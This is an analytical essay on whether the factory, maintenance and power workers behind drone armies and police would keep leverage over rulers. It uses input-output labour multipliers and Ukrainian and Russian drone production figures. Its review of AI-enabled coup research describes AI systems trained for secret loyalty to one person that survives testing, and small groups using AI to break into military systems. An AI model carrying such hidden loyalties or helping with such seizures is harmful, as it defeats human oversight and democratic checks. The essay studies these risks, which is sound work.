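# The industrial, maintenance and energy workforce behind automated armies and police

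## What automated enforcement would replace and what it would leave

States compel obedience through a coercive apparatus: the army, police, intelligence services and prisons, with their equipment. Until recently, nearly all of its work required people. Frontline enforcement, which means watching, arresting, guarding, dispersing and fighting other people, required someone on the spot or, after remotely piloted aircraft arrived, someone at the controls. Drones, robots and software now do part of that work, and several writers on artificial intelligence expect them to do most of it one day. These machines still need people to assemble and repair them, lay the cables that carry their data and run the power stations that supply their charging points. Whether this support workforce would have any leverage over a ruler who no longer needed soldiers or police is a separate question, and the best-known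 arguments about AI and political power mostly rest on an assumed answer.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Rulers depend on officers, clerks and constables to carry out orders, and any of them can do it badly or not at all. Rulers also depend on people who work and pay tax, and they can stop too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) treats this dependence as central to why states serve their citizens. Following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, it argues that states which needed an educated workforce and a motivated army had reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Even tax collection relies more on voluntary compliance than on constant force. Autocrats need less cooperation from their citizens, but a totalitarian state still has to find people to staff its secret police.

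Kulveit and colleagues identify two ways security forces restrain a government. First, it cannot too badly mistreat its forces, or the part of the population they come from, because the forces can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Second, the forces can refuse particular orders, collectively or individually. Automation weakens both restraints. A drone has no relatives in the crowd, and it has no discretion if it works as its makers intend. Kulveit and colleagues add that an AI-equipped state might predict unrest and break it up early, which would take away revolution as a last resort. In their scenario nobody has to plan this, because governments automate to save money and keep up with rivals, and citizens lose their influence in the process.

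### The AI-enabled coup

Three months later, *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) described the deliberate version. The report comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. It starts from the same dependence. Military force requires personnel, government requires civil servants and the economy requires a broad workforce, so even a dictator shares power with many others. AI systems that surpass human experts could do those jobs. A ruler has to earn and keep the allegiance of human staff, but developers could train AI systems to obey one person from the start. The people replaced could then no longer limit the ruler's power by refusing to cooperate.

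They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state might insist, perhaps in a crisis when few people are checking, that military systems put presidential orders first. A company executive might build in a secret loyalty that survives testing. Or a small group might keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to design weapons or break into the army's systems. None of these plots requires a fully automated army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other units stayed out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the point to keeping power as well as taking it. Dictators now depend on supporters who can desert them, and a totally loyal police force of drones and robots would end that dependence.

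Some scholars doubt that automation will replace front-line enforcers so easily. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that AI gives autocrats great powers of surveillance, but they still rely on henchmen to enforce their orders, and those henchmen can shirk, defect or disobey. This objection weakens as robots learn to do more physical tasks. A different objection would apply even if robots could make arrests.

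### The people behind the machine

Automating the work of soldiers and police would not by itself replace the people who make, repair and charge their weapons. Forethought defines the AI it considers as able to control robots that replace manual labourers as well as soldiers. On that basis, its report concludes that strikes and civil disobedience might stop working.

Replacing the workers who build, maintain and power automated weapons is harder than replacing soldiers and police. Following someone down a street and firing is a narrow task for a drone. Replacing the workforce that supports the drone requires machines that can splice cable, change a turbine bearing and trace a fault in a forty-year-old substation. These jobs require general-purpose robots, which can do many different physical tasks without being rebuilt or reprogrammed for each. If automated weapons arrive some years before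 such robots do, a ruler with an obedient army will still depend on human workers during those years.

Forethought comes close to this point in discussing a secret military build-up. It says that raising a serious force today takes many people a long time, which makes the project almost impossible to hide. The people who build the force are therefore a check on the ruler, and on Forethought's account that check lasts until AI automates physical labour as well as design.

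The support workforce also extends far up the supply chain. Direct labour is work on the machine itself, in final assembly or upkeep, such as replacing a cracked rotor on a police drone. Upstream labour supplies the parts, materials, energy and tools. It includes mining the copper used in the drone's motor and running the power plant that charges its battery. Most upstream workers have no particular reason to think they are equipping the police, and most of what they produce goes to other customers. A strike by them would therefore hit hospitals and households as well as the state.

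A government would still largely need to keep the workers behind its automated forces content, as it does with soldiers and police. Mechanics and grid operators might walk off the job if it brutalised their families and neighbours. But these workers would have much less power to refuse an order. A soldier told to fire on a crowd can see the crowd and has to choose at that moment. A technician charging batteries receives no such order and may never learn what the batteries were for. To refuse, the technician would have to decide in advance to stop ordinary work, on much weaker evidence.

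Support workers would also have little time to stop a coup. It can be over in days, and the plotters can use machines that are already built and charged. Mechanics start to matter in the following months, as batteries age and parts run out. Any leverage the support workforce has probably affects whether the plotters keep power more than whether they seize it.

### Numbers, skill and organisation

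Leverage is how much harm workers can do to a ruler by stopping work. It depends on how soon the stoppage has an effect and how hard the workers are to replace. Arguments about leverage tend to conflate how many people the machines need, how scarce their skills are, and whether they can act together, though the answers to these questions can easily differ.

The more people a ruler depends on, the more of them the ruler must pay, watch and keep reasonably content. But fifty thousand assemblers have much less leverage than one would expect from their number if a newcomer can learn the job in an afternoon.

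Workers' leverage can depend more on how scarce their skills are than on how many workers there are. Much industrial work relies on tacit knowledge, which workers gain through practice and nobody has fully written down, so a ruler cannot get it by seizing the manuals. AI might erode this advantage even without robots. In AI-directed labour, an AI guides a person with little skill through a manual task step by step, so a ruler could draw replacements from a far larger pool. Workers would then have less leverage, even though their number would stay the same or rise.

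Even workers who cannot be replaced have to stop work together, because the police can deal with one engineer who walks out. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* suggests that industrialisation made such cooperation unusually effective by gathering large numbers of workers into economically important organisations in cities, where they could form unions and strike. The essay presents this as a hypothesis and acknowledges that there is no single accepted theory of what caused democracy. If the hypothesis is right, automated enforcement may not recreate those conditions. Maintenance crews might work in twos and threes at scattered sites, for different contractors, in view of the cameras they service.

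A small workforce is easier both to organize and to control. Three hundred specialists can reach an agreement more easily than a hundred thousand assemblers can, but a ruler can also afford to pay them lavishly, house them apart from everyone else and watch their families.

### The petrostate comparison

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) is the strongest statement of the opposite view, that rulers would no longer depend on their citizens at all. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, uses the US government's 2017 tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to estimate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all its physical labour. The estimate is that output would double roughly every year. Such an economy would need no people because it would have full closure, where closure is the share of its own parts,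 energy and labour that a production system can supply.

Binder argues that governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need has helped keep governments accountable. An automated economy would need no defence workers to build its weapons and ever fewer soldiers to use them. Rulers who get their revenue from oil can already ignore their people, and often do. Full automation could put every state in the same position.

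Kulveit and colleagues make the same comparison using the political scientists' term "rentier state", which means a state that lives on outside income such as oil revenue. They add that such a state spends part of its income on keeping the elite and the military loyal. This limits the parallel, because a ruler who no longer depends on taxpayers still has to satisfy the soldiers. The ruler also needs oil workers, who have gone on strike against governments before. Oil therefore lets a ruler neglect most citizens but makes the ruler depend heavily on a few. A fully automated state would be freer of such dependence than any petrostate has been, but a partly automated one might closely resemble a petrostate, with technicians and grid operators in place of the oil workers.

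So the conclusion depends on automation being complete. Binder's own model of the transition suggests that, for a while, a ruler might depend on industrial labour more than before. The factories that would make the robots do not yet exist. Investors would compete for machinery and construction workers, and more people would plausibly take factory jobs while the boom lasted. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time.

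Binder also thinks it would matter less than one might expect if a few tasks resisted automation. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because people displaced from the other tasks could do the remaining one. This argument is good on the number of workers but weaker on their skills, since the tasks that are hardest to automate may well be those that take years to learn. It also doesn't address the possibility of a strike. If the remaining task is essential, workers who refused to do it would soon halt the other nineteen.

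### Enforcement in late 2026

Automation has gone furthest in watching people. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, counts some 700 million surveillance cameras in China, one for every two citizens. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that analysts estimate China has more than half of the world's surveillance cameras. Weber also describes language models taking over work that officers used to do in command centres, and writes that the ruling party wants a system that needs little human participation. In March 2025 police in a district of Hangzhou added a humanoid robot, Bin Xiaoxin, to a network that includes drones, four-legged robots and driverless cars.

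When Weber wrote, China's robots could identify suspicious behaviour and guide people, but they could not arrest anyone. The political scientist Minxin Pei, whom Weber quotes, argues that millions of informers, many of them unpaid, have done more to suppress dissent than cameras or AI. Weber partly agrees, since the system has been able to watch, listen and, to some extent, process information, but has not been able to act physically.

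In the United States, several hundred local police forces now hold waivers that let them use AI-navigated drones for surveillance, according to *First Came the Flock Cameras. Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones* (Ludwig, 2026), which appeared in August. Guariglia (2026) wrote on 30 November in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that Americans have no laws protecting them from police enforcement by armed drones and robots. United Nations talks on autonomous weapons ended that month without a firm commitment, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Russia had blocked formal negotiations on a treaty and that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028.

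### Policing and war

Weber notes that patrol robots need downtime for recharging and maintenance, but the Chinese plan is to have enough of them to patrol around the clock. Against an unarmed population, the machines mostly need charging, cleaning, repairs and an occasional replacement. In war, an enemy jams them and shoots them down, so attrition (the rate at which a force loses machines to destruction, wear or accident and must replace them) is far higher.

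In a hypothetical example, a police force with 10,000 drones that each last four years has to buy 2,500 a year. An army that keeps the same number in service but loses each one after a week has to buy 520,000 a year, about two hundred times as many. If the drones are alike, assembly hours rise by the same factor.

A drone that has exploded must be replaced, while a police fleet needs maintenance year after year. A state at war therefore depends on its factories, and a halt in production could leave its units short of drones within weeks. A state that only polices its own people depends more on technicians and electricity. It could keep operating through a long factory strike with the machines it already owned, but a power cut would stop them once the batteries and generators ran down.

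An automated police state can run on far fewer workers than an automated army, so its workers are less able to restrain a ruler. This holds only while the population is unarmed. If people learn to bring down drones or get their own, the state's losses rise towards those of an army, and it needs its factory workers again.

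## How to count the workers behind a machine force

A short formula gives a first estimate of the support workforce. Suppose a state keeps N machines in service and each lasts T years on average. The state then has to replace N/T machines a year. Each new machine takes b hours of final assembly, plus upstream labour. Let k be the total hours, direct and upstream, for every hour of assembly, so that a new machine takes kb hours in all. Each machine in service also needs m hours of upkeep a year. If one person works H hours a year, the workforce W is:

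W = N(kb/T + m)/H

In an invented example, a state keeps a fleet of 100,000 drones. Each takes 50 hours to assemble and 36 hours a year to maintain, though real drones differ widely in both. With k at 4, a new drone takes 200 hours of work in total. If it lasts two years, that is 100 hours a year, or 136 with upkeep, and with a working year of 1,800 hours the whole fleet needs about 7,600 people. If each drone lasts only one month, the state has to build it twelve times a year, and the fleet needs about 135,000 people.

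| Average life of a drone | Assembly workers | Upstream workers | Upkeep workers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 280 | 830 | 2,000 | 3,100 |
| Two years | 1,400 | 4,200 | 2,000 | 7,600 |
| One month | 33,300 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 135,300 |

If its drones lasted two years, the state would have to field about 1.8 million of them to need that many workers. In the formula, doubling the fleet raises the headcount at least as much as doubling the rate of loss. In practice, the rate of loss varies far more than the size of the fleet. A state can hardly multiply its fleet by a hundred in a few weeks, but the life of a drone can fall from years to days once it comes under fire. An analyst who is unsure of k by a factor of two and of T by a factor of fifty should therefore refine the estimate of T first.

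Upkeep alone takes 2,000 people in this example, however long the drones last. In the earlier example, where the police and the army each have 10,000 drones, the police would need about 480 workers at these rates and the army about 58,000. Including upkeep lowers the ratio of army to police workers from 200 to 120.

The formula describes a fleet that already exists. Building the first 100,000 drones would take 20 million hours of work, so a ruler who wanted them within a year would need 11,000 workers for that year, more than the fleet would need afterwards to sustain it. The formula also omits the upstream labour of making spare parts and generating electricity for charging, which matters most for a long-lived police fleet. The simplest remedy is to give m its own multiplier.

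### Where the multiplier comes from

Nobody can directly time all the work in a supply chain. A motor factory buys copper wire, the wire mill buys electricity, and the power company buys motors. In the 1930s Wassily Leontief, an economist at Harvard, found a way to account for such loops. His input-output table has a row and a column for every industry. The row lists who bought the industry's product, and the column lists what the industry bought. Dividing each purchase by the buyer's total output gives the amount of steel, power or glass used to make one unit of the buyer's product. Leontief (1973), in *Structure of the World Economy*, called these ratios "cooking recipes" and noted that economists increasingly took them from engineers as well as from statistics.

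The US government took up the method partly to find out what would happen to arms workers when the war ended. According to *The Leontief-BLS partnership* (Kohli, 2001), the Bureau of Labor Statistics hired Leontief in 1941, when it was starting a study of demobilisation. In a 1944 article, he used the resulting table to examine how employment would change when the government stopped buying planes, guns, tanks and ships. For this purpose the table measured labour in years of work, whereas his earlier tables had used dollars. The Bureau also compiled a 20-sector table for Germany, which the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency, used to plan how to cripple the German economy. This is similar to working out where a strike by workers would do the most damage.

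The labour behind any set of goods is:

L = l(I − A)⁻¹y

Here y lists the goods delivered to the final buyer, in this case the new machines. A is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the amount of industry i's product that industry j uses up to make one unit of its own. I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The list l gives each industry's own hours of work per unit of output, and L is the total number of hours.

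The UK Ministry of Defence's *Background quality report* (2026), which describes how the ministry counts jobs, explains that the inverse in the middle is the sum of an infinite series. Making the goods y uses up inputs Ay, making those inputs uses up A²y, and so on, so total output is (I + A + A² + …)y. If R is the sum in brackets, the terms after the first add up to AR, so R = I + AR and therefore R = (I − A)⁻¹.

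An invented economy with two industries shows the arithmetic. One industry assembles drones, each of which takes 50 hours of labour and one set of parts. The other makes the parts, and each set takes 120 hours of labour and uses up a fifth of another set. With drones first and parts second, the rows of A are (0, 0) and (1, 0.2), and the rows of (I − A)⁻¹ are (1, 0) and (1.25, 1.25). To deliver one drone, the parts industry has to make one set for the drone, 0.2 of a set to replace what it used making that one, 0.04 to replace what it used making the 0.2, and so on, for a total of 1.25 sets. The drone therefore takes 50 hours of labour in assembly and 1.25 × 120 = 150 hours upstream, or 200 hours in all, so k is 200 / 50 = 4.

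Real tables have dozens or hundreds of industries, but each cell works the same way. The Ministry of Defence's *Annex A* gives a worked example in which £5,497 million of spending on ships creates £175 million of extra demand for metal products. An average worker in the metal products industry produces £152,436 a year, so the spending supports 1,147 jobs there.

### Real multipliers

Statistics offices publish such figures for whole economies. Britain's Office for National Statistics covers 105 industries. It divides the jobs in each industry by the industry's output, uses the Leontief inverse to add the suppliers' jobs, and divides the total by the direct jobs to get the industry's employment multiplier. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment and Total Requirements Matrix* gives the jobs in all industries behind $1 million of each industry's product. The Bureau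 withdrew the tables on 6 February 2026 because of an error in the underlying data, and promised corrected ones with its next projections.

For military aircraft, BAE Systems estimates that its Air Sector business employed 12,400 people in 2023 and supported another 35,000 in its supply chains, so k, the ratio of total to direct workers, is about 3.8. The Aerospace Industries Association's *2024 Facts & Figures* puts 1.3 million of America's 2.2 million aerospace and defence workers in the supply chain, which makes k about 2.4.

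Wing-makers count as direct employees if an aircraft firm makes its own wings, and as supplier workers if it buys them, so the difference between the two figures does not necessarily mean that Americans build aircraft with less help from suppliers. Both figures also include designers and office staff, so neither is strictly a ratio to hours of assembly. Both come from bodies that benefit from looking like large employers.

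A high multiplier can simply mean that an industry has few workers of its own. The Economic Policy Institute's *Employment multipliers per $1 million in final demand, all private-sector industries* lists 0.72 direct jobs and 2.72 supplier jobs for oil and gas extraction, so k is 4.8. Crop production has more of both, with 6.96 direct jobs and 5.18 supplier jobs, but its k is only 1.7. The value of k will therefore change as factories automate. If robots halved assembly time in the two-industry example to 25 hours, the 150 upstream hours would remain and k would rise from 4 to 7. An analyst who kept the old multiplier would estimate the labour in a drone at 100 hours instead of 175.

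Multipliers also go out of date. In August 2026 the Ministry of Defence cut its estimates of indirect jobs for the two previous years by up to 17%, mainly because newer tables showed more output per worker. The ministry also assumes that whatever it buys from an industry is typical of that industry, which is doubtful for a product such as a missile seeker.

The Office for National Statistics states that the multiplier assumes the structure of the economy stays the same and employers can find all the labour they want. Neither would be true in a large strike. The multiplier therefore measures how many people work on the machines in ordinary times, but not how far output would fall if some of them stopped, which is its most important limitation for the study of leverage.

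### Whom to count

British figures show how much the count depends on which jobs are included. The Ministry of Defence's *British weapons jobs rise by more than 50% in a year* counts 5,900 jobs in 2024/25 making weapons, ammunition and fighting vehicles for the ministry, and 462,000 roles in UK defence as a whole, 78 times as many. The ministry's *MOD supported employment estimates 2023/24* (2025) gives 151,000 jobs at contractors working for the ministry in 2023/24 and another 121,000 at their suppliers, before a later revision. Nearly all the other defence roles that year were held by service personnel and civil servants, many of whom a machine force would replace.

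The wider boundary includes many workers whose jobs are supported by military spending but who could stop work for months without grounding a drone. About 48,000 of the 121,000 supplier jobs were in a category that combines technical work with finance and other business services. This category includes engineers the ministry could hardly spare as well as people who sell it insurance.

The usual tables also leave out some workers the machines depend on. Kohli describes how the Bureau's economists moved investment out of the table of purchases between industries, because a bakery that makes more bread needs more flour but not necessarily more ovens. A multiplier from such a table therefore excludes the people who built the factory, and there can be many of them. According to Semiconductor Digest, a large chip plant takes 30 to 40 million work-hours to build, or roughly 17,000 to 22,000 working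 years. These workers have a good deal of leverage over a ruler who still wants the plant, but little once he has it.

The count also omits workers abroad if the table covers only domestic production, as the British ministry's does. A state that imported all its motors and chips would have a low k even though it depended heavily on foreigners. Leontief's solution was to add rows and columns until the table included the flows from outside, and he sketched a version for the entire world.

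A wider count includes the people who feed, house and treat the workers. BAE Systems estimates that its aircraft workers and their suppliers supported another 23,200 jobs by spending their wages, about one for every two jobs in the business and its supply chain. At that rate, the 7,600 workers behind the invented fleet would support about 3,700 more. Leontief's first tables went further and treated households as an industry, with consumption as its input and labour as its product. Counting this way includes the farmer who feeds the welder and the doctor who treats the farmer. That is reasonable for a siege lasting years, but it overstates the workforce required in a shorter crisis, because workers can stay on the job without much of what they normally buy.

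Many workers spend only a small part of their time serving the army and police. If a power company has 1,000 employees and the police use 1% of its electricity, an input-output table assigns ten full-time jobs to the police. That is a fair measure of the labour the police use, but if the employees strike, all 1,000 stop work, and the police cannot keep their electricity on by persuading ten of them to return.

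Which workers to count depends on the purpose of the count. To assess workers' leverage, it probably makes most sense to count separately those whose absence would stop the machines within a week, within a month and within a year. The one-week count might be a few hundred technicians and grid operators, while the one-year count would include many of the parts makers and some of the people who train them.

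### The smallest industry that can function

Assigning the police a share of a power company's staff equal to their share of its output assumes that the company could shrink in proportion. Leontief's method makes this assumption for every industry, because with fixed recipes half the output takes half of every input. But real industries have a minimum workable scale, the smallest plant and workforce with which they can produce anything.

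Part of that minimum comes from staffing posts around the clock. Each post takes 8,760 hours a year, or nearly five people working 1,800 hours each. A state that wants one technician always on duty at each of 200 drone bases needs about 970 technicians, even if almost nothing breaks.

Equipment also sets a minimum. Semiconductor Digest describes chip plants with 2,000 process tools in one cleanroom. A ruler who needed 1% of such a plant's chips could not get them by running twenty of the tools, because every chip passes through many different processes. Switching to another plant may not work either, since the OECD's *The chip landscape* (2025) finds that one fabrication plant has limited scope to substitute for another.

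Skilled workers also have to be replaced. In a 2010 passage reproduced in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, the novelist Charles Stross imagines a field that needs only 500 specialists. Maintaining that number would require training 20 new specialists a year, as well as their future teachers. An industry can run for some years without these trainees and teachers, but it then shrinks as people retire.

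An industry's headcount, the apparatus's share of it and the smallest workforce that could still serve the apparatus can differ widely. Suppose a national grid employs 50,000 people and the army, the police and their suppliers use 2% of the power. Their share is 1,000 workers. But if the smallest grid able to reach every barracks, drone factory and data centre needs 8,000, a ruler willing to cut off everyone else's power could dismiss at most 42,000 people. Most national statistics give only the headcount and the share, not the minimum that limits how far a ruler can cut.

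The few published guesses at the minimum number of people needed concern whole civilisations. Stross put the number needed to maintain current technology at no fewer than 100 million. His upper limit, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010), was about a billion, roughly the population of the rich industrial countries plus China's industrial zones. The economist John Quiggin gets a similar upper limit from history in *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* (John Q, 2025). The members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, made nearly everything a modern economy needed, and their combined population did not reach a billion until 1980.

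Quiggin's ceiling has better support than Stross's floor because it is based on economies that existed. Neither is much use for estimating the smallest population that could keep an automated police force running, because both men had in mind a society with airlines, universities and hospitals, and they counted children and pensioners along with workers. A ruler content with cruder drones could manage with far fewer people, and one who could import chips and motors would need fewer still at home, as long as the foreign suppliers kept selling.

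## Building drones in large numbers

The worked example used an invented figure of 50 hours to assemble a drone. The best evidence on real assembly times comes from the war in Ukraine, because no country had built drones in such numbers before. The figures range from under half an hour of assembly for a small attack drone to several hundred hours of factory work for a long-range one.

### Half an hour of assembly

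A first-person-view (FPV) attack drone is a small four-rotor aircraft whose pilot steers using its camera feed and usually flies it into the target. Assembly starts with the frame, typically a few flat carbon-fibre plates that a worker bolts together. The worker then screws a motor to each of the four arms and solders each motor's three wires to the board that controls motor speed, making twelve joints, not counting the battery lead. The worker next adds the flight controller (a small computer that keeps the drone level), the camera, the radio receiver, the video transmitter and their antennas, then loads the software, checks that each motor turns the right way and fits the propellers. Careful makers also fly the drone briefly before packing it.

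At Vyrii Industries, a Ukrainian manufacturer, one person used to build each drone alone and finished four to six a day. In May 2026, *A drone made every three minutes* (Volynskyi, 2026) reported that the company now divides the work among a line of nine people. For example, one assembles the frame, the next mounts the motors and a third does the wiring. The line finishes a drone every three minutes, which comes to 27 worker-minutes per drone. The old method took 80 to 120 minutes, assuming an eight-hour day, so the line needs about a quarter to a third of the labour.

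The 27 minutes exclude managers, storekeepers, time when the line stands idle and, above all, the people who made the motors, circuit boards, cameras, batteries and explosives. An inspector also checks every drone at the end of the line, which adds three minutes if the inspector is a tenth person. The figure, which the company gave when describing its methods at a trade conference, may well be the pace on a good day.

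Even so, it implies a surprisingly small assembly workforce. One line that kept up this pace for 1,800 hours a year would make 36,000 drones. Ukraine expects to build about 7 million drones of all kinds in 2026, according to Meduza's *Why Ukraine’s defense industry may have hit a ceiling* (2026). If they were all FPV drones and every factory matched Vyrii, about 1,750 people could assemble them. In July, President Zelensky gave a figure of 10 million a year, according to Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026), which would take 2,500 people on the same assumptions. Larger drones take much longer to build, and most factories are probably slower. But even if each assembler made four to six drones a day, the old pace, 7 million FPV drones would need only 5,200 to 7,800 assemblers.

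A Ukrainian brigade needs around 2,500 FPV drones a month but actually uses several hundred, according to *Game of drones*, a 2025 study by Nieczypor and Matuszak for the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw. Vyrii's nine people could assemble 2,500 in 125 hours, or about three working weeks.

Nine people working ordinary weeks could assemble 10,000 FPV drones in about three months, which weakens Forethought's argument that a military build-up would involve too many people to stay secret. They would still have to buy 40,000 motors and find a supply of explosives, so suppliers would be the people most likely to notice.

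### Employment in Ukraine's drone industry

Outsiders can count Ukraine's drones and drone companies more easily than its drone workers. Nieczypor and Matuszak report that 183 new aircraft manufacturers registered in 2024, up from 41 in 2022, almost entirely because of drones. Volunteers also assemble drones in home workshops.

Revenue allows a rough estimate of employment. The industry took in up to 100 billion hryvnias in 2024, or about $2.4 billion. If firms earned between $50,000 and $100,000 per worker, which is a guess, they employed between 24,000 and 48,000 people. They made about 2.2 million drones that year. If all of these had been FPV drones, each assembled by one person, assembly would have occupied about 1,600 to 2,400 people. Unless the guess is badly wrong, most of the industry's workers did other work, such as designing and testing drones, making parts or building larger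 aircraft.

The industry is nevertheless short of skilled workers, many of whom are at the front or have left the country. Meduza reports that some firms are opening plants abroad, partly to raise money. The shortage probably matters most for engineers and experienced technicians, since a newcomer can presumably learn one station on an assembly line within days.

### Hours in a Shahed

Russia's main long-range attack drone is the Geran-2, its version of the Iranian Shahed-136. The Shahed reportedly carries up to 90 kilograms of explosive and can fly more than 2,000 kilometres. Russia builds the Geran-2 at Alabuga, a special economic zone in Tatarstan, where workers make the airframe and assemble the drone. They cut and glue composite material, cure it in a drying chamber and paint it.

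Faragasso and Albright (2024), in *Youth Exploited for Military Drone Production at the Alabuga Special Economic Zone*, describe a leaked staffing plan from early 2023. Both work at the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington. Alabuga planned for more than 1,100 people on each day shift, including designers, planners and support staff. The engineering and management departments accounted for 242 people, of whom 136 were student interns.

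The Institute also estimated that the plant was making about 4,700 drones a year (Albright, Anokhin and Faragasso, *Alabuga's Production Rate of Shahed 136 Drones*, 2024). It had no production records for 2024, so it used the Ukrainian air force's counts of drones launched and assumed that Russia launched everything Alabuga built. The estimate matches the average for January to July. Including August, when launches nearly doubled, raises the average to 444 a month, or about 5,300 a year. Kyiv Independent's *Russia ramps up production of Shahed drones, decoys at Tatarstan plant* (2024) relayed a higher figure from CNN of 5,760 drones in the first nine months of 2024, or about 7,700 a year. Alabuga's contract with Iran had called for 226 a month.

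At 1,800 hours a year each, 1,100 people would work just under 2 million hours. The staffing plan covers the day shift, and a second crew of the same size would double the total. Dividing the hours by each output figure gives a wide range of hours per unit.

| Basis for 2024 output | Drones a year | Hours per drone, one crew | Hours per drone, two crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with Iran | 2,700 | 730 | 1,460 |
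| Albright and colleagues | 4,700 | 420 | 840 |
| CNN | 7,700 | 260 | 520 |

The top row compares planned staff with planned output. The other rows compare planned staff with estimates of actual output. Alabuga may have beaten its schedule partly by hiring more people than planned, which would make the true figure higher, but students who spent their mornings in class would have worked fewer hours than the table assumes. A range of 260 to 840 hours seems reasonable for 2024. Leaving out the engineers and managers would lower that range by about a fifth.

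Even the low end of the Alabuga estimate is more than 500 times the labour on Vyrii's line, but this overstates the difference. Vyrii's workers assemble parts made by others, while the Alabuga figure includes airframe production and office work. The Alabuga figure also leaves out some work. Albright and colleagues note that other Russian firms took over the production of warheads and anti-jamming units. Military Times' *Behind attacks on Ukrainian cities, Russia is building a drone empire* (2025) places engine development in Perm and the production of electrical components in Tomsk.

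### Russian output and jobs in 2026

Ukraine puts Russia's capacity at 36,000 Gerans a year, according to Meduza's *Documents from Russia’s state nuclear corporation show plans to expand output* (2026). Ukrainian military intelligence has also said that Russia plans to build 60,000 long-range strike drones and 50,000 decoys in 2026. The strike drones include models outside the Geran family, so the 60,000 and 36,000 figures are not directly comparable. The capacity figure might cover only the newer jet-powered Gerans, because Euromaidan Press' *Russia builds 3,000 jet drones monthly to counter Ukrainian interceptors, HUR says* (2026) gives a rate for jet drones that also comes to 36,000 a year.

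The figure of 60,000 is best treated as a target. In August 2025 Vadym Skibitskyi, the deputy head of Ukrainian military intelligence, said Russia planned to produce 79,000 drones that year, including 40,000 Geran-2s (Romanenko, *Ukraine's intelligence*, 2025). By November his figures had fallen to at least 70,000 drones and 30,000 Shahed copies (RBC-Ukraine, *Russia to produce 120,000 guided bombs and 30,000 Shaheds this year*, 2025).

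Estimates of the daily rate also conflict. *Russia Could Soon Produce 500 Shahed and Jet Drones Daily* (Litnarovych, 2026) cites a projection that output of all long-range types would rise from 142 a day in January 2026 to 455 in December. Ukraine's top commander said in January that Russia was already making 404 a day, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Ukraine's top commander says Russia plans big boost in drone production* (2026). The lower starting point fits better with later evidence, because Skibitskyi said Russia planned 11,000 drones for August, or about 355 a day, which is close to the projected rate for that month.

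Employment at Alabuga is also hard to establish. The zone added 25,000 jobs in 2025, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's high-security economic zone* (2026), which puts total employment there in the tens of thousands. Many of those people work in industries other than drones. CSIS's *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory* (2026), a satellite study from a Washington think tank, links about 15% of the zone's facilities to drone production. That share is a poor guide to the number of drone jobs, since the facilities vary greatly in size and some of the 15% are housing. The study also finds enough completed housing around the drone factory for about 20,000 workers. RNZ (2025) reported that Albright's team thought the housing under construction in July 2025 could eventually hold 40,000.

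Labour hours per drone give another rough estimate of the workforce. At the 2024 range of 260 to 840 hours each, building 36,000 Gerans a year would take between 5,200 and 16,800 people. The lower half of that range is more likely, because factories usually need less labour per unit as output grows. Decoy production and drone plants elsewhere in Russia would add to the total.

Such numbers matter less to a ruler when workers are easy to find. In December 2022 Alabuga had hired only 16 of the 479 people it needed for drone production, and in January 2023 almost three-quarters of posts were still vacant. By September 2023 it was delivering more drones than its contract required. It had filled the gap largely with students and young foreign women, many of them recruited under false pretences. Iran also helped by supplying 600 disassembled drones and training about 100 students for two months.

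Faragasso and Albright explain that inexperienced people can quickly learn many of the steps in making an airframe. Alabuga planned teams of eight trainees under three experienced workers for the simplest airframe work. If the trainees walked out, Alabuga could probably replace them within weeks. Losing the three experienced workers would do more harm, and leadership posts had been among the hardest to fill.

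### What saves labour and what resists

Besides saving time, dividing the work means that each person on Vyrii's line has to learn only about three minutes of it. The inspector sends a faulty drone straight back to whoever made the mistake, and Volynskyi reports that this way of working helps assemblers learn faster. The short tasks also make assemblers easier to replace. Any one of the nine can hold up the line by walking away, but only until someone else learns the task.

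Cheaper materials can save labour too. The Ukrainian company Fire Point builds the body of its long-range FP-1 drone from laser-cut plywood pieces that slot together, according to dev.ua's *The production of Ukrainian FP-1 drones has caught up with the Shahed*. The Shahed's airframe has internal spars and ribs, and its carbon-fibre parts have to cure in an autoclave, a pressurised oven. Fire Point was making about 100 FP-1s a day at $55,000 each, compared with an estimated $193,000 for a Shahed in 2023. The lower cost is only indirect evidence of saved labour, because the FP-1 also has a smaller, simpler engine.

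Russia makes its Gerbera decoys from plywood and foam, but it is expanding its supply of carbon fibre for the Geran-2. Meduza reports that a new production line, due for completion in 2027, could make 500 tonnes of fibre a year, enough for 28,000 airframes at about 18 kilograms each. Production of the Geran-2 therefore depends on a specialised plant and its operators, whereas many workshops can cut plywood.

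Engineers can also make a drone easier for machines to assemble by using fewer parts, shaping them to fit only one way and replacing loose wires with plugs or printed circuits. Machines already place most components on circuit boards, so combining the flight controller, motor controller and video transmitter on one board leaves fewer connections to solder by hand. It is less clear how far any drone factory had automated final assembly by late 2026. The gains at Vyrii came from reorganising work that people still do.

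Wiring is one of the harder tasks to automate. A cable bends when a robot grips it, so the robot has to find the loose end, guide it past other parts and hold it still for soldering, all of which people do largely by feel.

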